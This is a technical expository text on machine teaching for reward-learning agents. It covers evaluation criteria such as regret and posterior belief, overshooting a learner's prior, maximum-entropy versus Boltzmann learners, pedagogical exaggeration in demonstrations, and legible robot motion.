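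Suppose the true reward is 1 for option x and 0 for option y, written (1, 0). After a lesson, Ana gives the true reward a probability of 0.6 and a rival reward of (0, 3) a probability of 0.4. Ben gives a probability of 0.5 to the true reward and 0.5 to a different rival, (5, 0), which also favours x. Each learner picks the option with the higher mean reward under their own beliefs. Ana's means are (0.6, 1.2), so she picks y and loses 1, while Ben's are (3, 0), so he picks x and loses nothing.

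| Criterion | Ana | Ben | Better taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true reward | 0.6 | 0.5 | Ana |
| Distance from the true reward to the mean reward | 1.26 | 2 | Ana |
| Probability of rewards that favour x | 0.6 | 1 | Ben |
| Regret from acting on the mean reward | 1 | 0 | Ben |
| Regret averaged over the belief | 0.4 | 0 | Ben |
| Divergence from the true noisy policy (β = 1) | 0.29 | 0.27 | Ben, barely |

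Ana chooses wrongly because the rival reward she considers has a larger difference in value between x and y than the true reward does. With the same probabilities for the rewards, she would choose x if the rival valued y at less than 1.5. She would also choose x if she acted on her most probable reward, or chose the option most likely to be best. The divergences in the last row are close because Ben's noisy policy gives x too high a probability. If his rival reward valued x at 6, his divergence would be 0.39 and Ana's would be lower, although Ben would still choose correctly.

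Removing a false belief can make behaviour worse. Suppose a learner gives probability 0.4 to the true reward, 0.4 to Ben's rival and 0.2 to Ana's rival. The mean reward is (2.4, 0.6), so the learner picks x. A lesson that eliminates Ben's rival raises the probability of the true reward from 40% to 67%, but the mean becomes (0.67, 1) and the learner switches to y. A noisy learner switches without eliminating the rival completely, once the evidence against it passes ten to one. Mirenzi and Admoni prove a general version for learners who eliminate rewards. They show that a lesson that keeps the true reward lowers the learner's average agreement with the true reward if the eliminated rewards agree with it better than the learner's belief does on average.

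Averaging alignment over the learner's belief can give the teacher more information than measuring the alignment of the mean. Suppose the weights are directions in a plane, and the learner considers every direction in a half-circle equally likely, with the true direction exactly in the middle. The mean then has an alignment of 1 with the truth, but the average alignment of the directions the learner considers possible is only 0.64. This spread does no harm if the learner acts on the mean in one known task, but it matters if the learner samples from its belief. It also shows how much the learner still has to find out.

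Experiments also show that a method can recover the reward weights less accurately and still produce a better policy. Choi and Kim compared several methods on a 24 by 24 grid with 36 reward weights. The weights from maximum-entropy learning were 6.05 away from the true ones, compared with 0.85 for maximum margin planning, which looks for a reward that separates the expert's policy from all others. Yet the policy from maximum-entropy learning lost only 0.33 in value, compared with 10.74 for maximum margin planning. Some of the larger distance may be due to scale, since multiplying all the weights by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged.

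Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured regret, divergence between trajectory distributions and distance between rewards for 500 random reward functions, and found relatively little correlation among the three. Demonstrations designed to teach still beat ordinary expert ones on all three measures, so the choice of measure didn't change their conclusion.

### Matching the criterion to the purpose

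When the learner will do one known task, regret is the natural measure. It is in units of reward, so the teacher can add it to any reward lost while demonstrating. Measuring by regret also makes exact teaching possible for a learner who assumes a noisy demonstrator. In the muddy field with mud worth −1 or +1, one dry walk at β = 1 gives the learner a mean value for mud of −0.46. The learner stays dry and has no regret, though it is only 73% confident that mud is worth −1.

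However, a policy with a high average return can still carry a serious risk. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for a policy that comes within ε of the best possible return with probability at least 1 − δ under the learner's posterior. The learner can check this condition without knowing the true reward. By this standard, with ε = 0.5, Ana should choose x even though y has the higher mean, because x is good enough with probability 0.6 and y with probability only 0.4.

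If the learner will face new tasks, the teacher should care more about the reward itself. Suppose Ana and Ben now have to choose between x and a new option z, which both know is worth 2. Ana correctly picks z, because her mean value for x is only 0.6. Ben's mean value for x is 3, so he picks x and gets 1 less than z would have given him.

High confidence in the truth protects against such surprises. If the truth has probability p and the learner picks the policy with the highest mean reward, its regret in any task is at most (1 − p)/p times the most that any policy could gain over the right policy under the rivals' average reward. This holds because the learner's policy must score at least as well under the mean reward as the right policy. The protection depends on the rivals' rewards being bounded. In the choice between x and y, Ana would need more than 75% confidence in the truth to be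 safe from a rival that values y at 3.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, take a more direct approach and average the regret over a family of environments. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to rule out wrong rewards that another environment would expose. Their algorithm extends SCOT by selecting environments that expose different constraints, then selecting feedback within them. In tests on small grids, learners taught this way had no regret in environments not used for teaching, while learners given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback still had some. The algorithm assumes perfectly rational feedback, though, so these results may not carry over to a learner with a finite β.

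Sometimes researchers want to know the reward itself, such as what motivates a mouse in a maze. For this case, Bajgar and colleagues aim to reduce the entropy of the posterior over rewards, which is equivalent to maximizing the expected log probability of the true reward. A learner that only has to act can stop investigating a choice once it knows which action is better, but someone studying the reward also wants to know how much better it is.

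How closely the learned policy matches the true one is a suitable measure when the learner has to predict behaviour. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) selects demonstrations that let a person infer a robot's reward weights and then work out its policy. If the person wrongly predicts a step with little reward at stake, the error adds almost nothing to regret, but it could still put them in the robot's way.

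Even a teacher who cares only about regret may need another measure to plan the lesson, because regret can stay the same while the learner makes progress. Suppose that, after watching dry walks in the original field, the learner has to cross a second one where staying dry has a reward of −0.8 and mud still has a reward of −1. With β = 1 and even odds at the start, the learner's mean estimate of the reward for mud is −0.46 after one walk, −0.76 after two and −0.91 after three. The learner therefore chooses the mud, with a regret of 0.2, until it has seen the third walk. A teacher who added a demonstration only if it immediately reduced the regret would never show the first one. The loss −log P(θ*|D) falls with every walk, from 0.69 to 0.31, 0.13 and 0.05.

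## How the learner's prior makes the best examples overshoot

A Bayesian learner combines what it sees with what it already believed, so representative examples can still leave it with the wrong answer. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, but the learner expects it to be fair, as confidently as if it had already seen ten tosses with five heads. If a teacher shows it ten tosses with eight heads, the learner pools them with its imaginary ten and estimates the chance of heads at 13 in 20, or 65%. Ten heads in a row would misrepresent the coin but bring the estimate closer to the truth, at 75%.

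Zhu calls this overshooting. For a large class of learners, a fairly simple calculation gives the amount of overshoot that minimizes loss plus effort, and part of that calculation carries over to rewards.

### Learners who only need totals

The order of the tosses makes no difference to this learner. It needs only the number of tosses and the number of heads. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, because the rest of the data has no further bearing on the unknown quantity. An exponential family is a set of probability distributions for which the summary is a simple sum. Its members have the form

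p(x | θ) = h(x) exp(θ·T(x) − A(θ)),

where T(x) is a short list of numbers computed from the example x, A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and h(x) doesn't involve θ. When the learner multiplies the probabilities of n examples, the exponents add. The likelihood of θ therefore depends only on n and on the total s = Σ T(x_i). For a coin, T(x) is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For a bell curve of known width, T(x) is x itself. If the width is unknown too, T(x) is the pair (x, x²).

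Zhu also assumes a conjugate prior, which has the same mathematical form as the likelihood. Such a prior acts like m imaginary examples with the total t, where m needn't be a whole number. After the lesson, the learner's posterior is proportional to

exp(θ·(t + s) − (m + n) A(θ)),

apart from a factor that the lesson doesn't change. The teacher controls s and n, but the learner draws its conclusions from t + s and m + n. The best s therefore has to make up for t.

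### First the totals, then the examples

Zhu's algorithm first treats n and s as if they could take any value and finds the pair that minimizes loss plus effort. If the effort term is convex, so is this problem, and any locally best solution is also the best overall. The algorithm then rounds n to a whole number and "unpacks" s, which means finding n examples that add up to it.

Unpacking is trivial when T(x) = x, because the teacher can show n copies of s/n. It is harder for a bell curve of unknown width. Three examples with a sum of 3 and a sum of squares of 5 could be 0, 1 and 2, or approximately 0.5, 2.15 and 0.35. In such cases the algorithm draws n random examples from the target distribution and adjusts them until their totals are as close to s as it can get, though this search can stop at a local optimum.

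The clearest result is for a learner who knows the variance σ² of a bell curve and has to learn its mean μ*. The learner's prior for the mean is another bell curve, with mean μ0 and variance σ0². The average of the best examples is then

μ* + (σ²/(nσ0²)) (μ* − μ0).

The prior acts like σ²/σ0² imaginary examples at μ0, which the teacher's examples have to offset. If both variances are 1, the learner expects a mean of 0, and the true mean is 10, then a single example should be at 20. Two examples should average 15, and 100 should average 10.1. For any number of examples, the total is 10 more than it would be if they averaged the true mean, so the average overshoots less as the number of examples grows.

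With a penalty of c per example, the best number of examples is 1/(2c) − σ²/σ0². At c = 0.05, the teacher should show nine examples, which could all be 11.1. Nine identical examples would be very unlikely under the true distribution, but this learner treats the variance as fixed.

When the formula for n gives a negative number, which happens if σ0² is below 2cσ², Zhu concludes that the teacher should show nothing because the learner is too stubborn to be worth the effort. This is right only if the learner already starts close to the truth. Suppose σ² = 1, σ0² = 0.1 and c = 0.1, and the learner expects a mean of 0 when the truth is 1. With no lesson, the impedance (loss plus effort) is 4.77. One example at 11 moves the learner's mean estimate exactly to 1 and lowers the impedance to −0.18. (The loss can be negative because it comes from a probability density.) The rule fails because it compares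 only lessons that cancel the prior, which an empty lesson can't do. With these numbers, one example is worth the effort whenever the learner starts more than about 0.1 from the truth.

### How much the overshoot gains

In Zhu's three-outcome example, where a cost of 0.3 per example cut the lesson to ten, the true probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The learner's prior acts like ten imaginary examples split 6, 3 and 1, and the algorithm shows the outcomes 0, 2 and 8 times:

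| Lesson | Impedance |
|---|---|
| Designed set (0, 2, 8) | 2.65 |
| Faithful set (1, 3, 6) | 4.51 |
| Ten random draws from the true distribution, average | 4.97 |
| The 3,215 examples found when examples were free | 956.25 |

Each set of ten includes 3 units of effort, so the difference between the designed and faithful sets comes entirely from the learner's belief. The table also shows that random examples teach badly because they are chosen without regard to the prior and, by chance, stray from the true proportions. The average random set falls 2.32 short of the designed set. Disregarding the prior, which is the faithful set's only fault, accounts for 1.86 of that. The best of 100,000 random lessons only equalled the designed set.

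Even the designed set doesn't fully correct the learner, whose average estimate is still (0.30, 0.25, 0.45). To make that estimate exact with ten examples, the teacher would have to show the three outcomes −4, 3 and 11 times, which is impossible. An exact correction takes at least 50 examples, split 0, 15 and 35.

In Zhu's last case, the learner must infer both the centre and the shape of a three-dimensional bell curve centred on (0, 0, 0). The learner's prior acts like one imaginary example at (1, 1, 1). With a penalty of 1 per example, the algorithm chooses four points at the corners of a tetrahedron. They add up to (−1, −1, −1), which exactly cancels the imaginary example. Their coordinates are also slightly correlated, in the direction that cancels the correlation the learner would otherwise infer from the imaginary example. These four points have an impedance of 1.69, compared with an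 average of 9.06 for random sets of four points and 1.99 for the best of 100,000 such sets.

These calculations apply to learners whose beliefs have a convenient form. For other probabilistic learners, the denominator in Bayes' rule has no simple formula. *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching* (2016) proposes estimating it from random samples and choosing the examples by sampling too.

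### The totals of a demonstration

The maximum-entropy learner fits Zhu's description closely. It gives a demonstration the probability exp(β θ·μ(ξ))/Z(θ), which is an exponential family with the feature counts μ(ξ) in the role of T(x). When transitions are deterministic and all demonstrations start in the same place, the log-likelihood of n demonstrations is

log P(D | θ) = β θ·s − n log Z(θ), where s = Σ μ(ξ_i).

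The learner's conclusions thus depend only on n and the summed feature counts. If the demonstrations start in different places, each starting point has its own Z(θ), so the learner also needs to know how many began at each. Recent work still fits rewards with this likelihood, usually with β set to 1, as in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026).

*Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula for a learner with the soft action probabilities of the causal-entropy model. The formula fits this model without discounting because the log probability of each action then contains the soft value of the next state minus that of the current state, and these terms cancel along a path except at the ends. With γ below 1, they cancel only if the learner also weights later steps less in the log-likelihood.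 *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that does this, so in a deterministic environment this learner needs only the discounted feature counts.

In the 2008 trajectory model, as Snoswell and colleagues write it out, random transitions add a term to the log-likelihood that doesn't involve θ, so the totals are still sufficient. In the causal model, random transitions mean that the value the walker expected after a move no longer cancels the value of the state where the walker landed, so the learner needs to know which outcomes were lucky besides knowing the totals.

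### Where the best totals put the learner's belief

Zhu's convenient prior isn't necessary for finding the best totals. With any prior P(θ), the maximum-entropy learner's log posterior at the true reward is

log P(θ* | D) = β θ*·s − n log Z(θ*) + log P(θ*) − log ∫ P(θ) exp(β θ·s − n log Z(θ)) dθ.

Hold n fixed and treat s as if it could vary continuously. The first term is linear in s, and the next two don't contain it. The integral adds up exponentials of linear functions of s, and the logarithm of such a sum is always convex. Because it has a minus sign, the whole expression is concave, so any peak is the highest one. Its slope with respect to s is

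β (θ* − E[θ | D]).

At a peak in the interior of the possible totals, the slope is zero and the posterior mean equals θ*. The prior affects which totals meet this condition, but not the condition itself. If the learner's mean weight for a feature is too low, the teacher can improve the lesson by including more of that feature in the demonstrations.

This criterion favours examples that lead the learner to assign high probability to the true reward function. It doesn't measure the learner's behaviour, but when that probability is high, a learner who acts on its posterior mean will also act correctly, in this task and in any other with the same features.

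The same expression gives the value of another demonstration. If the teacher keeps s at its best value as n grows, log P(θ*|D) rises at the rate E[log Z(θ) | D] − log Z(θ*). This rate is never negative, because log Z is convex and the posterior mean of θ is θ*. For long lessons it is about d/(2n), where d is the number of independent features. If the teacher's objective subtracts a small penalty c for each demonstration, the teacher should therefore stop after roughly d/(2c) demonstrations, which is consistent with the 1/(2c) in Zhu's formula for a single mean.

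### A path through a garden

Suppose a walker chooses between two paths that differ only in that one passes through a garden. The garden's true weight is θ* = 1. The learner has β = 1, and its prior for θ is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. According to the learner's model, someone who is just out walking will choose the garden with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731. After n walks, of which k pass through the garden, the log posterior is

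kθ − n log(1 + e^θ) − θ²/2,

plus a constant. To make θ = 1 the most probable weight, the teacher needs the slope at that point to be zero:

k − 0.731n − 1 = 0, so k/n = 0.731 + 1/n.

With ten walks, the share through the garden should be 0.831, which the teacher has to round to a whole number of walks. Eight garden walks put the learner's most probable weight at 0.90. Seven, the number of walks closest to the faithful share, put it at 0.58, and nine put it at 1.24.

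This calculation sets the posterior's mode, its most probable value, to θ* because the mode has a simple formula. Maximizing log P(θ*|D) instead sets the posterior's mean to θ*. In this example, the posterior has a longer tail toward high weights, so its mean is slightly above its mode. With ten walks, the mean reaches 1 when the share is about 0.817.

For a bell-curve prior with mean θ0 and variance σ0², the surplus of garden walks over the faithful number is

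(θ* − θ0)/(βσ0²).

In the example, the surplus is one garden walk, however long the lesson. A learner with β = 0.5 needs a surplus of two because it learns less from each walk. The surplus can also be negative. If the learner's prior mean were 2, it would overrate the garden, and the teacher should show fewer garden walks than a typical walker would take. In a lesson of ten walks, the best share of garden walks would then be 0.631. The best examples always overshoot the true value in the direction away from the prior mean, which can be up or down.

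A teacher does not need to overshoot for a learner without a prior. When three of four demonstrated walks are garden walks, Ziebart and colleagues' basic learner, which only matches feature counts, infers a weight of 1.10. The Bayesian learner's most probable weight after the same four walks is 0.51. In their taxi experiments, however, Ziebart and colleagues used a fitting method that pulls the weights toward zero. A teacher would have to overshoot for a learner using that method too, because the pull has much the same effect as a prior centred on zero.

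### Totals that no lesson can reach

With three walks, the garden formula gives a required share of 1.064, which is impossible. Even if all three pass through the garden, the most probable weight reaches only 0.88. The teacher needs at least four walks.

A lesson's average feature counts are always a weighted average of the counts of individual trajectories. If we plot the possible averages with one axis per feature, they fill the smallest convex shape that contains every trajectory's counts. For the garden, this shape is the line from 0 to 1. With many features, it can have very many faces. If the best averages fall outside the shape, the teacher has to use the best point on its boundary, as in the lesson with no examples of the first outcome.

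A longer lesson eventually solves the problem. A noisy demonstrator has some chance of taking any trajectory, so the faithful average lies strictly inside the shape. The surplus stays the same size as n grows, so its effect on the average shrinks until the best average is inside too. A learner who assumes a more reliable demonstrator can need a much longer lesson. At β = 5, the faithful share of garden walks is 0.993, which leaves so little room for the surplus that the teacher needs 30 walks to put the mode at 1.

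Some features can't vary, such as the goal in the muddy field, which every route reaches exactly once. The condition E[θ | D] = θ* therefore applies only to features the teacher can vary.

Rounding also matters, because a teacher can show eight or nine garden walks but not 8.31. The rounding error can be up to half a walk at any length of lesson, compared with a surplus of one walk in this example. Its effect on the inferred weight still shrinks as the lesson grows, because each walk changes that weight less.

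The same obstacle arises for learners who update after every demonstration. Kamalaruban and colleagues' learner moves its weights by a step size η times the difference between the feature counts it sees and those it expects. To correct it in one step, a demonstration would need counts equal to the learner's expected counts plus (θ* − θ)/η. If a learner with η = 0.5 starts at θ = 0 in the garden example, it expects 0.5 gardens per walk, and the ideal demonstration would pass through 2.5 gardens. Kamalaruban and colleagues further restrict the teacher to trajectories that its policy could produce. They call a set of demonstrations rich when it always contains one that moves the learner nearly straight toward θ*, and their guarantee of fast teaching depends on the set being rich.

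### Why the overshoot has to shrink

In a short lesson, a teacher can't go far wrong by showing only garden walks. Four out of four give a most probable weight of 1.04, which is almost exactly right. But each further garden walk pushes the learner toward a higher weight. The following table ignores rounding and gives the most probable weight under three fixed policies for choosing walks:

| Walks | Share that would put the mode at 1 | Mode at a fixed share of 0.731 | Mode at a fixed share of 0.831 | Mode if every walk passes through the garden |
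|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.831 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.741 | 0.95 | 1.49 | 3.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 5.25 |

As n grows, the data overwhelm any fixed prior that allows for every weight, and the learner's belief concentrates on the weight whose expected feature counts match the average it has seen. If the share of walks through the garden is 0.831, that weight is 1.59. If every walk passes through the garden, no finite weight matches the average, because a walker with any finite weight would occasionally take the other path. *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models* (2011) gives the general rule that a finite best fit exists only if the average lies strictly inside the set of attainable averages. A learner without a prior would therefore keep raising its weight forever. With a prior, the weight is finite after any given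 number of walks, but it still rises without limit as the walks accumulate.

To teach a weight exactly, a lesson's average has to approach that of someone simply doing the task. So in a long lesson, the advantage of a designed set over a random one comes less from overshooting than from removing chance variation. A teacher with 1,000 walks would show 732 through the garden, while a random set of 1,000 would typically land about 14 above or below the expected 731.

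When the learner considered only three weights for mud, showing only dry walks was the best long-run way to teach −1 because −1 was the most extreme of the three. When the learner considers a continuum of weights, there is always a more extreme one it could infer instead. A teacher may still exaggerate to distinguish the true reward from particular rivals, but that is a separate reason for departing from typical behaviour, and it doesn't depend on the prior being wrong.

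### Why totals are not enough for a Boltzmann learner

In the garden example, the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy learners agree because the walker makes only one choice. With more than one fork, they can draw different conclusions from the same totals. Suppose that going left at a fork leads straight home, and going right leads to a second fork, where one path passes through the garden and the other avoids it. Nothing else about the routes matters to the walker. The learner has β = 1 and starts with even odds on whether the garden is worth 1 or 0:

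| Route | Boltzmann probability if the garden is worth 1 | Boltzmann probability if it is worth 0 | Boltzmann learner's belief that it is worth 1 | Maximum-entropy learner's belief that it is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.269 | 0.5 | 35% | 39% |
| Right, avoiding the garden | 0.197 | 0.25 | 44% | 39% |
| Right, through the garden | 0.534 | 0.25 | 68% | 63% |

The first two routes have identical feature counts, and neither goes through the garden, so the maximum-entropy learner treats them alike. The Boltzmann learner takes the turn to the right as a sign that the walker wanted the garden, which partly offsets the evidence from the later decision to avoid it.

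The difference comes from the denominators. The maximum-entropy likelihood has a single denominator, Z(θ), which is the same for every route from the same start, while the Boltzmann likelihood has a separate denominator at every state along the route. Each of these depends on θ, so the Boltzmann learner's conclusion depends on which states the demonstrator passed through. The number of times the demonstrator took each action in each state is a sufficient summary for this learner. In a large environment, that list of counts is far longer than the list of features.

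Part of the method still applies to the Boltzmann learner, because log P(θ*|D) is concave in the number of copies of each demonstration for any Bayesian learner who treats demonstrations as independent. But the teacher no longer has a short list of totals to solve for, or the condition that the posterior mean should equal θ*. Instead, the teacher has to compare log P(ξ | θ*) for each candidate demonstration with the average of log P(ξ | θ) over the learner's current belief. In the best mixture, the gap between the two is the same for every demonstration the teacher uses, and no unused demonstration has a larger gap.

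## Why the clearest demonstration is often not the best performance

Suppose a learner with β = 1 watches someone choose among three options, A, B and C. The learner considers two reward functions possible and equally likely. The options are worth 10, 9 and 0 under the true reward function, and 9, 4 and 10 under the other.

| Option | True worth | Worth under the rival | Difference | Probability under the truth | Probability under the rival | Learner's belief in the truth |
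|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.268 | 0.73 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0.269 | 0.002 | 0.99 |
| C | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0.00003 | 0.730 | 0.00005 |

Someone who only wanted to maximize reward would choose A, which leaves the learner 73% confident in the true reward function. A teacher who chooses B gives up one unit of reward but raises that confidence to 99%. The learner starts at even odds, so B's advantage doesn't come from correcting a mistaken prior. B teaches better because it would be a strange choice under the rival reward function, whereas A is sensible under both.

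Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* that a demonstration can raise the learner's belief in the true reward by being more likely under that reward or less likely under the others. B is 2.7 times less likely than A under the true reward, but 148 times less likely under the rival.

### What the learner compares

For a maximum-entropy learner, or for any learner here who sees a single choice, the evidence from a demonstration is

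log [P(ξ | θ*) / P(ξ | θ′)] = β (θ* − θ′)·μ(ξ) + log [Z(θ′) / Z(θ*)].

The last term is the same for every demonstration, and in the example it is only 0.002. The rest is β times the "Difference" column. When there is only one alternative reward, θ′, the clearest demonstration is therefore the one that would score highest if the reward were θ* − θ′, and an ordinary planning algorithm can find it. A demonstration that scores very well under both rewards has a difference near zero, so it teaches the learner almost nothing about which reward is correct.

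Five demonstrations of A would give the learner about as much evidence as one of B, with no loss of reward. Exaggeration is therefore most useful when the learner will see only a few demonstrations.

How much the teacher gains by exaggerating also depends on what the learner believes about mistakes:

| Learner's assumption about the demonstrator | Belief in the truth after A | Belief in the truth after B |
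|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 54% | 64% |
| β = 1 | 73% | 99% |
| β = 5 | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| Always picks the best option | 100% | undefined |
| Picks the best option 70% of the time, otherwise any of the three at random | 89% | 50% |

A learner who assumes perfect choice gives B a probability of zero under both rewards, so the posterior after seeing B is undefined. This learner doesn't need an exaggerated demonstration, because A already rules out the rival reward. At β = 0.1, even B is weak evidence. Exaggerating increases the learner's confidence most at values of β between these extremes, where the learner tolerates mistakes but finds large ones surprising.

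The last row shows that expecting mistakes is not enough for a learner to benefit from exaggeration. This learner considers all mistakes equally likely, and B is a mistake under either reward, so seeing B leaves the learner at even odds. A Boltzmann learner considers larger mistakes less likely. B is a mistake of one unit under the true reward and six units under the rival, so this learner takes it as evidence for the true reward.

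### Doing, observing and showing

Ho and colleagues turned this reasoning into a model of how people demonstrate, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2016. The first two of its three layers are the Boltzmann demonstrator and the literal learner. The demonstrator is just doing the task and produces a demonstration ξ with the Boltzmann probability P_doing(ξ | θ). The literal learner assumes this and has a posterior P_observing(θ | ξ) proportional to P_doing(ξ | θ) P(θ).

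A person who is showing the task anticipates the observer's conclusion and favours demonstrations that lead to the right one:

P_showing(ξ | θ*) = P_observing(θ* | ξ)^α / Σ_ξ′ P_observing(θ* | ξ′)^α.

α sets how strongly the teacher favours clear demonstrations. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as α grows the teacher settles on the clearest demonstration. In the three-option example, a person doing the task chooses B 27% of the time, while the teacher chooses it 58% of the time at α = 1 and 96% at α = 10.

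Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with the concept "even numbers". If a teacher drew three even numbers at random from a finite list, with repeats allowed, the sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} would be equally likely. But a learner who saw {2, 2, 2} would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2".

The showing equation doesn't include the reward the teacher earns, so the model makes two equally clear demonstrations equally likely even if one earns a very low reward. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) later modeled a demonstrator who tries both to complete the task and to change what the observer believes.

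The equation's results also depend on which paths are listed as candidates. Suppose one path would make the observer 99% confident and 99 others would leave the observer at 50%. At α = 1, the teacher takes the clear path only 2% of the time because there are so many unclear ones. Ho and colleagues' algorithm shortens the list by leaving out paths that exceed a maximum length or would be extremely unlikely under every reward.

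### Two ways to the same goal

A teacher can sometimes be clear without sacrificing reward, because several demonstrations may earn equal reward while one of them makes it easier to tell the possible reward functions apart. Ho and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a grid of six squares in two rows of three. The walker starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is either X, in the top left corner, or Y, in the top right.

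Two paths reach X in two moves. The inner path goes up and then left, and the outer path goes left and then up. Let a be the probability that someone heading for X takes the outer path, and b the probability that they take the inner one. For someone heading for Y, let d be the probability of the outer path to X and c the probability of the inner one. The proof assumes that all four are positive and that

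a ≥ b and c > d.

In words, a person who wants X is at least as likely to take the outer path as the inner one, and a person who wants Y is more likely to stray into X by the inner path. It follows that ac > bd. Adding ab to both sides gives a(b + c) > b(a + d), and therefore

a/(a + d) > b/(b + c).

The left side is the observer's belief in X after the outer path, and the right side is that belief after the inner path. A teacher who follows the showing equation with any α above zero is therefore more likely to take the outer path.

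To put numbers on this, suppose every move costs 1, there is no discounting, β = 1, and a walker who wants Y can pass through the X corner and keep going:

| Path to X | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Boltzmann learner's belief in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 0.412 | 0.032 | 93% |
| Inner | 0.369 | 0.050 | 88% |

A maximum-entropy learner would draw the same conclusion from both paths. They have the same length and end at the same square, and Ziebart and colleagues' model assigns equal probability to paths with equal reward. The learner's conclusions would differ only if it had to guess before the walker arrived. After one step left, the walker is closer to X than to Y, but after one step up, it is equally close to both.

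Ho and colleagues write that both of the proof's assumptions hold for a Boltzmann demonstrator. They hold in the table, but not in every version of the field. Suppose that stepping into either corner ends the walk, moves carry no penalty, γ = 0.99, β = 1, and the right corner is worth 10. The inner path is then slightly clearer. A walker who wants Y has two good alternatives to stepping into X from the top middle square, but only one from the bottom left, so the walker is less likely to step into X by mistake from the top middle. The difference has little practical effect, since the learner's remaining doubt is below 0.01% after either path.

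In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022) trained an artificial teacher that also made its demonstrations clearer without performing the task any worse. The task was to draw two coloured balls. Drawing orange twice, or pink and then orange, reached goal 1, while drawing orange and then pink reached both goal 1 and goal 2. The teacher earned an extra reward when the goal was predictable from its demonstration. To show goal 1, it learned to draw pink and then orange. It avoided orange and then pink because that sequence also fits goal 2, and it avoided orange twice because the first orange ball doesn't show which goal is meant.

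### Walking in circles

The model of showing also predicts that teachers will sometimes repeat themselves within a single demonstration, which Ho and colleagues call looping. It occurs when a teacher can make an informative move, return to the same place by moves that reveal little, and make the informative move again. People in their experiments looped more when they were teaching.

In the field with a penalty of 1 per move, the step left from the start is strong evidence for X, adding 2 to the Boltzmann learner's log odds. Stepping back to the right subtracts only 1.43, because a walker in the bottom left square who wants Y has two equally good routes, back to the right or up through the X corner, and would step back only half the time. Each round trip therefore adds 0.57. A teacher who takes the outer path directly makes the learner 93% confident in X. One round trip beforehand raises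 this to 96%, two to 98% and three to 99%.

Each round trip also reduces the teacher's reward by two units, so looping makes sense only if moves carry little penalty for the teacher. But the learner has to believe that moves are penalized. If it thought that they weren't and that rewards weren't discounted, it would consider a step away from the goal as good as a step toward it, and would learn nothing from the loop.

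A maximum-entropy learner learns nothing from these loops, because a round trip earns the same total reward whichever corner is the goal, and it ends where it began. Loops do inform this learner if they pass through something whose reward differs between the rival hypotheses. In another of Ho and colleagues' tasks, coloured tiles are either safe, with a reward of 0, or dangerous, with a reward of −2. If a colour is safe and the only rival hypothesis is that it is dangerous, every visit to a tile of that colour adds 2β to the maximum-entropy learner's log odds for the truth. The clearest demonstration then keeps circling on the safe colour for as long as the rules allow. Discounting would limit the total, since later visits would add less to the feature counts.

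Endless loops also cause problems for the learner's model. Ziebart and colleagues warn that the sum Z(θ) over all paths can fail to converge when paths can be arbitrarily long, even if every reward is negative. For their taxi data, they compared each trip only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes and discarded trips that were too cyclic. A learner built this way might discard a demonstration in which the teacher looped to help it learn.

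### Robots that signal where they are going

Robotics researchers had found a similar effect a few years earlier, in motion rather than rewards. Suppose a robot and a person are clearing a table with two objects left on it. If the robot's hand moves straight toward one of them, the person may not know which until the hand has almost reached it. The person can tell much sooner if the hand swings out to the side, away from the other object.

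Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that people had tended to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, expressed the difference using Bayes' rule. Predictable motion maximizes the likelihood P(ξ | G) of the path ξ given the goal G, and legible motion maximizes the posterior P(G | ξ).

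The observer in this work is a maximum-entropy learner who sees an unfinished path. It expects a path with probability proportional to exp(−C), where C is the path's cost. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, derive what this observer believes when the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q. They approximate the sum over all possible continuations by the cheapest one, which gives

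P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)),

where V_G(q) is the lowest cost of getting from q to G. The cost the robot has already spent is missing because it is the same for every goal and cancels. The observer therefore judges the robot only by where it is now, however wasteful the route there was.

The legibility of a whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way, with more weight on early moments:

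legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt.

To find a legible path, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, start from the most predictable path and repeatedly adjust it to raise this score. When C is half the squared speed added up over time, the most predictable path is a straight line, and the adjusted path bends away from the wrong goal. Animators have long used exaggeration for this purpose, but here it resulted from the optimization and was not programmed into the robot.

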